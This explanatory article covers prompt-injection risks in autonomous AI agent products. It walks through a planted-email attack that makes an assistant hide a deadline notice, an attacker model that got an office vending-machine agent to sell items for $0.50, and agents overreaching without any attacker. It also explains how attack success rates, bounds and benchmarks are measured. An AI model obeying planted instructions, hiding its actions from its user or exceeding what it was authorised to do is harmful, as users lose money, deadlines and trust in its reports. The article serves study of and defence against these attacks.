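# Safety testing and safeguards in autonomous AI agent products

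## What is an autonomous agent product, and how can it be turned against its user?

An autonomous agent product is released software in which a language model carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to produce text, so on its own it can answer a question or draft a letter. An agent product also lets it open web pages, edit files, run code, send messages and spend money, with little human involvement between the request and the result.

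The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an association of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, defines an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue goals for a user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter criteria for the 30 products it catalogues. Each product must reliably make at least three tool calls by itself, be able to change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle loosely worded goals. A tool call is one action that the model asks the surrounding software to perform, such as opening a page or sending an email.

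### The agent loop

The model in an agent product only produces text. Separate software, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. The harness also gives the model tools, instructions and memory, and sets limits on what the model can do. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the repeated exchange between model and harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Suppose a developer asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The harness puts this request into a prompt with standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends the prompt to the model. The model can return either a final answer or a tool call, and here it calls a tool to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The model may then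 call a tool to read another file or make an edit, and the cycle repeats until it returns a final answer. By then the diagram is already in the README. The final answer only describes the work, so the user has to trust it or check the file.

The prompt grows as the agent works. One request can set off hundreds of tool calls, each result stays in the prompt for later calls, and this history carries over to the user's next request. (When the prompt nears the model's length limit, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.) A sentence from a web page that the agent opened in its first minute can therefore still influence what it does an hour later.

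A plain chatbot has the model and the prompt but not the tools. Staufer and colleagues note that a chatbot usually does harm through a person who acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can run the code itself. With a chatbot, someone has the chance to read the output before anything happens.

### What is on the market

Products act in different settings, which security researchers call surfaces: coding, browser use, control of a whole computer, and apps the user has connected. A single product often covers several, so the types below overlap.

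The most familiar agent products are chat assistants with tools, such as ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026) describes an agent that gathers context across apps and files and produces documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, click and type on websites as a person would. Staufer and colleagues rate browser agents as riskier than chat assistants that only search the web, because browser agents can run in the background, start work when an event triggers them and complete transactions directly.

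Coding agents such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code read and change software projects and run commands, often on the developer's own machine. Some also work as general assistants, because almost anything on a computer can be done through code.

Business agents work inside a company's systems. Many come from agent builder platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, which let companies configure and deploy their own agents. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced Presence, which starts from a specific job, such as resolving billing issues, and gives the agent only the knowledge and system access that job requires. The company deploying it decides what the agent may do, when it needs approval, and when a person should take over. The person talking to a business agent may well be a customer of that company, whose interests differ from the company's.

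The newest type of agent keeps working after the user has left. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI announced dots, always-on agents that each have their own computer. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as taking on "ongoing responsibility". Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and that users can reach the same dot through Slack and Microsoft Teams. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. In one household example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, it notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.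 Such tasks require a dot to read bills, shop pages and messages all day, mostly with nobody watching.

### How much the user still does

Agents vary widely in autonomy, and the most useful scale for it is based on the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and names its five levels after the role that remains for the user. To show that the levels do not depend on the agent's capability, the paper keeps the model, the tools and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022) the same and varies only how the work is divided between user and agent.

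| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the report | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search queries, summarizes pages on request, completes lines of code | Plans and directs everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then works in parallel with the user on separate parts | Edits the plan, takes over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asks which literature to explore further | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes |
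| 4 | Approver | Chooses sources, data and format; stops only for logins, access keys and sign-off | Approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers the finished report alone, working around every obstacle | Reads the activity log, presses an emergency off-switch |

A highly capable agent can be at autonomy level 1 or 2 if it has to consult its user before each action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can be very autonomous if it runs unattended all day. The developer therefore chooses how much autonomy an agent has, and can reduce it.

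*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale to rate risk, on the principle that higher levels call for stricter controls. Current products do not always fit one level. In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*, OpenAI told users of ChatGPT Work that they can "follow its progress, answer questions, change direction and approve important actions", which combines levels 3 and 4. Dots, which keep working on their own and ask before sensitive actions, look closest to level 4. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, so no product is at level 5 in the strict sense, where the user can do nothing except shut the agent down.

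Security becomes harder at Level 4, where the user sees only what the agent brings up for approval. Feng and colleagues warn that people who have disengaged from a task may approve requests without reading them, and that the agent may not reliably recognize which of its actions are consequential enough to ask about. An agent at this level may also hold passwords and other credentials, which makes it more valuable to anyone who can steer it.

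### Why an agent can take data for instructions

An attacker can steer an agent through its prompt, without breaking into any system. By the middle of a task, the prompt contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of every tool call so far, which may include web pages, emails and documents written by strangers. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the small units into which text is split for processing.

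Labels mark who wrote each part of a prompt. In Codex, each item of the initial prompt has a role that indicates how much weight its content should carry. Bolin lists the roles, from highest priority to lowest, as system, developer, user and assistant. Training can make a model follow such an order most of the time, but it doesn't guarantee that the model always will. In an ordinary database program, the programmer can send commands and customers' data through separate channels, so that a customer's name never runs as a command. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, and any text in it can affect what the model produces next.

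The developer also cannot train the model to disregard every instruction that arrives in a tool result. A user who asks a coding agent to install a program expects it to follow the steps in the program's README, and a user who asks an assistant to deal with a colleague's email wants it to do what the colleague asks, within reason. Agents are useful partly because they act on what they read, but it is hard for them to distinguish a colleague's request from one written by a stranger.

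An attacker exploits this through indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent will read so that the agent acts against its user. From here on, "prompt injection" on its own means this indirect kind.

### The planted email

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a public attack competition. A user asks an email assistant whether anything urgent has come in. The model calls the tool that fetches the inbox, and the harness adds the messages to the prompt. One is a notice about a critical deadline. Another looks like marketing, but an attacker wrote it and included instructions for the assistant.

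If the attack works, the model's next tool call marks the deadline notice as read. The model then writes the summary the user asked for, covering the other messages but leaving out the notice. The summary looks plausible, so the user doesn't notice the omission. In a contract matter, missing the deadline could cost a lot of money.

The attack looks like ordinary activity because email assistants routinely mark messages as read. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions that fit the agent's normal work. The summary omits the notice and the inbox no longer shows it in bold, so the user loses both of the usual chances to notice it. The product may well log its tool calls, but such logs are long and few people read them, so most users see only the final message.

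The competition made the attacker's job easier than it would normally be. Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to bring about. Someone sending a real email would first have to find out or guess what tools the assistant has and which message to target. These differences affect how often such an attack would succeed in practice, but the mechanism is the same and needs only an inbox that accepts mail from strangers.

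### What prompt injection is not

Several other failures resemble this one but call for different remedies. In a direct injection, the person typing to the agent is the attacker. For example, a customer might try to override a company's instructions to its billing agent to get a refund that the rules do not allow, which would make the company the victim. A jailbreak also comes from the user, but it targets the developer's safety rules, to get the model to help with something it was trained to refuse. The line between the two is blurry because one message can attack both sets of rules. In the email case, by contrast, the user has done nothing wrong and is the victim.

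Prompt injection differs from an ordinary software flaw because there is no faulty line of code to correct. If a bug in the mail program lets outsiders read the inbox, it does so regardless of what the model produces, and a programmer can find and fix it. The two problems can also occur together. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool can both run malicious code and return text that goes straight into the model's prompt. If an agent has lasting memory, planted text that gets into that memory can influence tasks long after the original email or page is gone.

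An agent can also overreach, taking an action beyond what the user authorized, without any attacker involved. For example, an agent asked to tidy an inbox may mark forty messages as read, including the deadline notice. The inbox would look the same to the user as it did after the attack, and the two cases could be distinguished only by checking the record of what the agent read and did. A filter that looks for malicious text wouldn't help, because overreach doesn't require any.

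### A dangerous combination

How much harm an injection can do depends mostly on what else the agent can reach. Practitioners speak of a "lethal trifecta", which the Frontier Model Forum lists as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. In the Forum's example, an email from an unknown sender directs the agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. This theft fails if any one of the three is missing. The agent never encounters the instruction if it reads mail only from trusted senders, has nothing to forward if it cannot open the sensitive messages, and cannot send them to the attacker if it can write only to approved recipients.

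The missed deadline shows that the third element needs a broad reading. No data left the inbox in that attack, so blocking outgoing messages would have made no difference. The agent needed only the power to change something the user relies on. An agent can therefore endanger its user when it combines private access and untrusted content with any power to act, including sending, deleting, buying or marking a message as read.

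Each restriction also removes something people want from the product. An email assistant that ignores unknown senders will miss messages from new clients, and one that can write only to a short list of recipients cannot reply to them. An always-on agent of the kind OpenAI describes, with a browser, the user's connected apps and permission to carry on unattended, has all three elements more or less by design. Its developer can narrow each of them, but removing any one entirely would make the product much less useful.

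## How is resistance to prompt injection measured, and what do the percentages mean?

An always-on agent reads untrusted content all day, so its safety depends heavily on how often instructions planted in that content work. Developers express this as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The same test of the same model can yield 0.56% or 32.5%, depending on what the tester counts.

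### Counting attempts and counting scenarios

Both figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a language model the company released in July. (A system card is a developer's report on the tests and safeguards behind a model or product.) The coding test has 40 scenarios, each a fixed situation with a task for the agent, a place where an attacker can plant text, and a harmful action the attacker wants the agent to take. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario, or 8,000 in all. About 45 attempts succeeded, across 13 scenarios.

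The rate per attempt is

successful attempts ÷ all attempts = 45 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 0.56%

The rate per scenario treats a scenario as lost if even one attempt in it succeeds:

scenarios with at least one success ÷ all scenarios = 13 ÷ 40 = 32.5%

The per-attempt rate is closer to the chance that one planted email succeeds, while the per-scenario rate shows how many situations contain any weakness. The two can differ widely. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

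A per-scenario rate means little without the number of attempts behind it, because extra attempts can only raise it. Many developers therefore report success within k attempts, which is the chance that an attacker who may try k times succeeds at least once. If one attempt in a given scenario succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. The tester then averages the result over all scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the same idea to jailbreaks from the defender's side: with a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all n.

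VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, operated a computer through the screen, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The 78.6% is probably the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, since it equals 11 out of 14 and Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios. In a set of 14, one scenario changes the result by about seven percentage points.

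The percentage also depends on what testers count as an attempt and as a success. Participants in the competition made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded with 8,648. Dziemian and colleagues report the success rate as 3.2% of attempts, but it would be 12.8% of submissions. In most scenarios, an attack also had to stay hidden to count as a success. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those left no trace in the final answer, so its published rate is 8.5%. By this standard, an email assistant that marked the deadline notice as read but still mentioned it in the summary would count as having resisted the attack.

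### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The cheapest kind of test, called a static benchmark, replays a fixed set of attacks against every new model. This makes results easy to compare, and a developer can repeat the test after each change to a model. Several figures below come from the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, a static benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Its July 2026 edition replayed 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on several models.

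People wrote the replayed attacks for other models. An attack that fails against a new model might succeed after a small change, but a replay cannot reveal this. Models that were targets in the competition face attacks tailored to them, so they usually look worse than their rivals. Anthropic left such models out of its September 2026 results.

An adaptive attacker, either a person or a program, revises its attacks after seeing how the target responds. Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers have easily beaten defenses with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Anthropic likewise warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

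Test attackers differ in how far they adapt. Shade, the Gray Swan program used in Anthropic's coding test, had already adapted to the test's 40 scenarios by attacking earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then ran it unchanged against Opus 5, so it had not adapted to the model under test.

Gray Swan later built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives results for both versions on the same 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 without injection safeguards, the old version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts, while the new one succeeded in 90.93% and at least once in every scenario.

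In the September tests, a filter for cybersecurity misuse passed some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, whose failures count toward the totals. This probably explains much of the rise in the old attacker's success rate, from 0.56% in July to 2.68%. It doesn't explain the 91% rate, because the stronger attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Anthropic regards the new version as a stress test rather than a forecast, since the attacker practiced on the same scenarios used in the test. The 91% rate almost certainly overstates the danger to an ordinary programmer, but the earlier low rate depended heavily on the old attacker's limitations.

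### The model alone and the product around it

Testers can attack a model alone, which shows what training has achieved, or a product with its safeguards running, which is closer to what users face. In July, Anthropic ran Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attacks succeeded, across 11 scenarios. No attacks succeeded with auto mode, which combines a detector for injected instructions with a second model that can block tool calls. Anthropic used the harness of its product Claude Cowork, but Cowork always runs at least the detector, so no Cowork user has the configuration that produced the 3.70% rate.

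In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic called results without safeguards "a lower bound on the practical robustness of deployed systems". That is usually reasonable, because a safeguard against injection should make attacks harder, but safeguards with another purpose can make them easier. In September's coding test with the older Shade, no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, while 9.77% of attacks succeeded on requests that the cybersecurity filter had redirected to Opus 4.8. The two groups of requests may differ in difficulty, but the filter seems to have made the system easier to hijack on this test than Fable 5.1 alone.

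Comparisons between companies have the same ambiguity. For the July benchmark, Gray Swan tested Claude models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public access points, which may include extra safeguards. OpenAI reports its result for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on.

Small test settings can also change the measured rate substantially. Gray Swan discovered that test runs labeled "without thinking" had let the newest Claude models reason before acting. The published attack success rate for Opus 5 in computer use without thinking was 0.39% in July and 3.57% in September, after the setting was corrected.

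### Why repeated attempts gain less than the formula predicts

On the July edition of Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15. If every attempt in every scenario had the same independent 3.1% chance, the result for 15 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.031)^15 = 1 − 0.969^15 ≈ 1 − 0.62 = 38%

This is almost twice the published figure. The discrepancy arises because 3.1% is an average over scenarios of unequal difficulty.

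Suppose that Sol were immune in 22 of the benchmark's 28 scenarios, and that each attempt in the other six had a 14.5% chance of succeeding. The average success rate for one attempt would be 6 × 14.5% ÷ 28, or 3.1%, which matches the published figure. With 15 attempts, the attacker would have a probability of 1 − 0.855^15, or about 90%, of breaking each of the six weak scenarios. The average over all 28 would then be 6 × 90% ÷ 28, or about 19%, which is close to the published 20.0%.

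Those odds are invented, and many other distributions would fit equally well. But any unevenness between scenarios lowers the figure, because some of the extra attempts go to scenarios where an attack has already succeeded and others to scenarios where none ever will. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k is a concave function of p, which rises steeply at first and then flattens, so its average over unequal values of p is always lower than its value at the average p. With an average of 3.1% for one attempt, the figure for 15 can be as low as 3.1%, if attacks always succeed in a few scenarios and never in the others, or as high as 38%, if all scenarios are equally hard. The figure is also lower when attempts resemble each other and so tend to fail together.

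The same calculation for Opus 5 starts from 0.2% on one attempt and gives 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3%. The published figure is 2.0%. Rounding matters more here, since 0.2% could be rounded from anything between 0.15% and 0.25%, but even 0.15% gives 2.2%.

The gap widens as the attacker gets more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the model's results on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark that allowed up to 100 attempts.

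| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Expected if all odds were equal | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

If attacks had been equally likely to succeed in every scenario, 100 attempts would have broken Opus 4.5 almost every time. The published 63% suggests that the attacks rarely if ever worked in many of the scenarios. The risk therefore falls mainly on some users. In the invented example, someone whose work resembles one of the six weak scenarios faces a 14.5% chance that any given attack will succeed, and most other people face no risk.

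The number of attempts allowed also changes how models compare. Sol's rate is about 15 times that of Opus 5 on one attempt and ten times within 15 attempts, so a buyer who sees only one of these ratios gets an incomplete comparison.

### What zero successes prove

No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios of the browser test with auto mode, a result The Decoder reported under the hopeful title *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The true success rate could still be above zero, because the test only rules out rates high enough that at least one attack would very probably have succeeded.

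If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios make 1,290 attempts, so the bound is 3 ÷ 1,290, or about 0.23%, which is roughly one success in 430 attempts.

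This bound assumes that ten attempts in one scenario are as informative as one attempt in each of ten scenarios, but the results without safeguards suggest they are less informative. About 48 attempts succeeded without safeguards, all in 11 of the 129 scenarios, whereas successes spread at random would have landed in about 40. Attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so after one fails, nine more failures add little information.

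The cautious approach treats only the scenarios as independent. Then n is 129 and the bound is about 2.3%, ten times higher. This bound applies to the share of scenarios that an attacker could break within ten attempts, so up to one in 43 could still be vulnerable. The correct bound lies somewhere between the results of these two assumptions, probably closer to the cautious one because the 1,290 attempts are clustered.

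For the same reason, a result of zero successful attacks is hard to distinguish from a result of one. One of 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 with auto mode succeeded, which Anthropic reports as 0.08%. This doesn't show that Opus 5 is safer with auto mode on, although the results without safeguards (3.70% against 31.5%, both with thinking) show a large difference between the models. To lower the upper bound to 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success.

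Both bounds also assume that future attacks will resemble those in the test. For the September version of the browser test, which had 110 scenarios, Anthropic developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, then used them on newer models. If the July attacks were developed in a similar way, the zero result shows that attacks built for an older model fail against the new safeguards. An attacker who had studied those safeguards might do better, and there is no formula for calculating how much better.

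### Why test rates are not real-world rates

Most test attackers have advantages that real ones lack. For example, the competition participants know the agent's task, and Shade practices on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. Anthropic notes that a real attacker usually cannot practice on the target this way and risks detection with every retry.

Testing only with attacks that have already worked raises the success rate further, because these attacks are harder to resist than the average malicious email. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, five times the model's rate in the open competition.

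Laboratory tests also don't measure how often agents encounter attacks. Anthropic selected its browser scenarios so that the model would always see the planted text, whereas a real agent reads mostly harmless pages. The expected number of hijackings is the success rate per malicious item, which these tests estimate, multiplied by the number of such items that agents read.

A low success rate can also look worse when it is multiplied across many targets. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes instead of retrying against one person. At a success rate of 0.2%, that email would hijack two agents on average, and each recipient would see at most one suspicious message. A popular product may process far more outside content in an hour than any test contains.

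Real attackers can also try things that no test includes. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. They gave the attacker one planted text and the agent one turn, so the bound does not cover attacks that build up over a longer exchange. The participants also did not run out of ideas, since successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition.

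These biases push the success rate in opposite directions, and no one has measured them well enough to correct for them. The rate is therefore most useful for comparing models under the same attacks, budget and safeguards, and is a poor estimate of the chance that a particular user's agent will be successfully attacked this year.

### How benchmarks wear out

Even comparisons become impossible once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the models being compared all score close to the maximum. This happened to Agent Red Teaming (ART), an earlier benchmark that Gray Swan developed with the UK AI Security Institute. Thousands of people had refined attacks against the models of the time, and Gray Swan kept those that worked on several of them. ART then measured how often attacks succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts in 19 scenarios. By June 2026, Claude models had scored near the maximum for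 several releases, and Anthropic stopped using ART as its main benchmark. In July it dropped ART altogether because the results no longer distinguished one model from the next. Its replacement, Gray Swan's newer benchmark, adds coding and computer use and reveals differences between models with fewer attempts.

OpenAI retired two older injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", in September 2026 for the same reason. VentureBeat describes the connectors test as a set of known attacks that yielded a single score, with no figures for repeated attempts. OpenAI's current automated test may not stay useful for long either, because GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of its indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, which leaves little room for a successor to improve. Gray Swan's benchmark was still informative at that point. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against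 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Saturation of a test is weak evidence that the underlying problem is solved, since a stronger attacker can make it hard again. Anthropic will use the stronger Shade as its main coding test from now on, so its published coding rates will jump even if its models improve.

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark difficult as attacks age by running new competitions and adding the results, but this means that results from different editions aren't directly comparable. Between July and September, the version that Anthropic reports grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, partly or wholly because the test included new attacks and some requests now went to an older model. Sol's rate was 20.0% on the July edition and 27.0% on a similarly enlarged set of 1,810 attacks. Comparing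 Sol's July figure with Astra's 8.5% would therefore understate how much OpenAI had improved.

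## What do developers test before they release an agent?

Before releasing an agent, developers attack it with software and human testers, fix what they can, and decide whether the remaining weaknesses are tolerable. OpenAI's system cards show how this work changed between ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, and dots, released in September 2026. In ChatGPT agent's hardest injection test, a third of the attacks succeeded. No automated attack on dots succeeded, but human testers found weaknesses, and OpenAI launched the product with some of them unfixed.

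### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

ChatGPT agent could operate a browser by looking at the screen, run code in a terminal, and read from connected services such as Google Drive. Its browser skills came from Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent with two versions, which used the models 4o and o3. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the share of attacks that ChatGPT agent and both versions of Operator resisted in the visual browser.

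| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions on a page | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Protecting data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Protecting data the agent would first have to fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |

ChatGPT agent also had a text browser, in which it resisted 99.5% of attacks. Those attacks were synthetic, whereas the tests in the table used situations that red-teamers had identified, which probably explains part of the gap. ChatGPT agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator on both data-theft tests, even though its additional tools gave it access to more data.

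OpenAI still released the agent. The scores cover only the model's behavior, and OpenAI had put other protections around the model, including filters it could update quickly, pauses for the user's approval, and limits on what the terminal could download. It also switched off ChatGPT's memory so that attackers could not use an injection to steal anything stored there. These protections must have stopped some of the attacks that got past the model, but OpenAI published no injection score for the whole system, so outsiders could not tell how many they stopped.

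The card also covers mistakes that no attacker provoked. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, though OpenAI thinks the true rate is higher because the test wrongly counted many correct runs as failures. The rate was 100% for financial transactions and changes to document permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. Staff also manually tested the agent on eight tasks in which it might easily have shared sensitive data by accident, and it passed all eight. With so few tasks, an agent that failed 31% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing them all.

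The agent also refused fewer requests for high-stakes financial actions, such as account transfers, which OpenAI did not want it to carry out. It refused 89% of these requests, compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator.

OpenAI's own testers and several cybersecurity organizations tested the agent before launch by attacking it. OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping real attackers. That is a fair reason to keep the attacks secret, but it doesn't explain why the system card omits how many attacks the testers tried and how many worked.

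### A model trained to attack

Human testers are expensive and produce too few attacks to train on safely, because a model trained to resist a small set of attacks may learn only to recognize that set. OpenAI therefore trained a language model, GPT-Red, to find new attacks.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as self-play because the attacker, GPT-Red, and a group of defenders improve by competing. Each round begins with an ordinary agent task, such as researching a question on the web, answering email or changing a program. The training software picks one place where an outsider could plausibly plant something, such as a search result or the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a harmful goal, such as extracting simulated private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, checks the result and revises the attack.

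When GPT-Red submits the final version of its attack, automatic checks reject it if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real outsider could not reach. The defender then works on its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its harmful goal, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes its original task. If the defender didn't have to finish the task, it could score perfectly by refusing to do anything. Reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded behavior more likely, then updates both models before the next round.

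As the defenders learn to block one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. In early experiments with only one defender, GPT-Red tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses made it probe each one, and many of the attacks it found against one defender failed against the others. OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power to train it as for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run.

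OpenAI reports that on scenarios from the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red had not seen these scenarios in training. Practice on the target explains some of its lead. GPT-5.5, with no special training, did about as well as the humans when it had to submit a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could try attacks on the defender first. In a separate exercise with ten data-theft scenarios against a Codex agent, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red also succeeded on harder ones.

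GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices, ordering stock and talking to customers. After practicing in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three goals its operators had set. It got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

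Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of whole classes of attack that it never tries.

### The same attacker in training and in testing

OpenAI trains its production models on GPT-Red's attacks, as it has done with attacks from weaker precursors since GPT-5.2. It then uses GPT-Red to attack the finished model and measure the result. The risk is that a model may learn to resist GPT-Red's usual attacks without becoming much harder for anyone else to hijack.

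Wallace and colleagues tried to guard against this by keeping some material out of GPT-5.6's training. They trained the model on the weaker half of GPT-Red's collected attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and left coding agents out of the injection training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the held-out set.

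Other tests of GPT-5.6 gave much better results. When GPT-Red attacked it afresh on the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. The model also withstood every human-written attack from the competition, after a person overturned one wrongly scored failure. The gap between 50% and nearly 100% comes mostly from how the testers chose the attacks. The worst results come from attacks selected for their strength, and the best from attacks people wrote months earlier against other models.

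TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct prompt injections, which come from the user, but far more often on indirect ones, which arrive through a tool or a document. OpenAI added these results to the model's card on August 3, after the card was first published.

GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, so failures fell about eighteenfold. On Gray Swan's benchmark, whose attacks OpenAI did not write, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell only about threefold. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because allowing 15 attempts shrinks the differences between models. Still, one would expect a smaller gain against outsiders' attacks if some of the improvement were specific to GPT-Red.

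OpenAI had a better test for jailbreaks. An attacker that had played no part in Astra's training wrote half of the prompts, so the test could reveal weaknesses against unfamiliar attackers. Splitting the prompts this way would be just as useful for prompt injection.

### Attacking dots

Dots needed separate tests because they read new mail all day without being asked. OpenAI used an internal version of GPT-Red to write malicious emails intended to make a dot disclose private information, forward mail or redirect payments. GPT-Red had information about the dot's task, tools and confirmation policy (the rules for when an agent must stop and ask the user), which is more than most real attackers would have.

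In the bulk test, each of 100 dots received 500 simulated emails, 334 harmless and 166 attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks was scored as successful. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.018% per attack email. If only the 100 runs count as independent, up to 3% of such inboxes could contain a successful attack. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, dots commonly flagged suspicious requests, held back from risky actions, and informed or consulted the user.

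A third of the mail in this test was hostile, which is far more than most people receive. A dot that has already flagged many suspicious messages may be more likely to flag the next one than a dot that has received none. The iterative test removes this effect by sending each email to a dot that has received none of the earlier versions. In each of 100 chains, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email based on the dot's response and tool calls. None of the 2,638 valid attempts succeeded. GPT-Red averaged about 26 valid attempts per chain, while Anthropic's coding test allows 200 attempts per scenario.

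None of the 19,238 attacks in the two tests succeeded. This is strong evidence that GPT-Red, in this form, cannot easily hijack a dot by email, but weaker evidence about other attackers, because Astra had trained against GPT-Red's attacks.

Teams of human testers from inside and outside OpenAI tried to hijack dots or extract data from them in realistic workspaces filled with invented data. The tests covered email, calendar, shopping and business tasks, and some of the dots had very broad instructions from their users. The dots withstood malicious attachments and hidden instructions, and they generally did not send data to outside addresses. Several testers tried and failed to collect sensitive data or add outsiders to internal meetings. The testers did find problems with how dots handled sensitive disclosures and when they asked for confirmation.

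In response, OpenAI rewrote parts of the confirmation policy and repeated selected scenarios. The new rules mitigated the problems in those scenarios, even when the user had told the dot never to ask permission and to work entirely alone. These results are weaker evidence of how well the rules work in similar situations that nobody tested.

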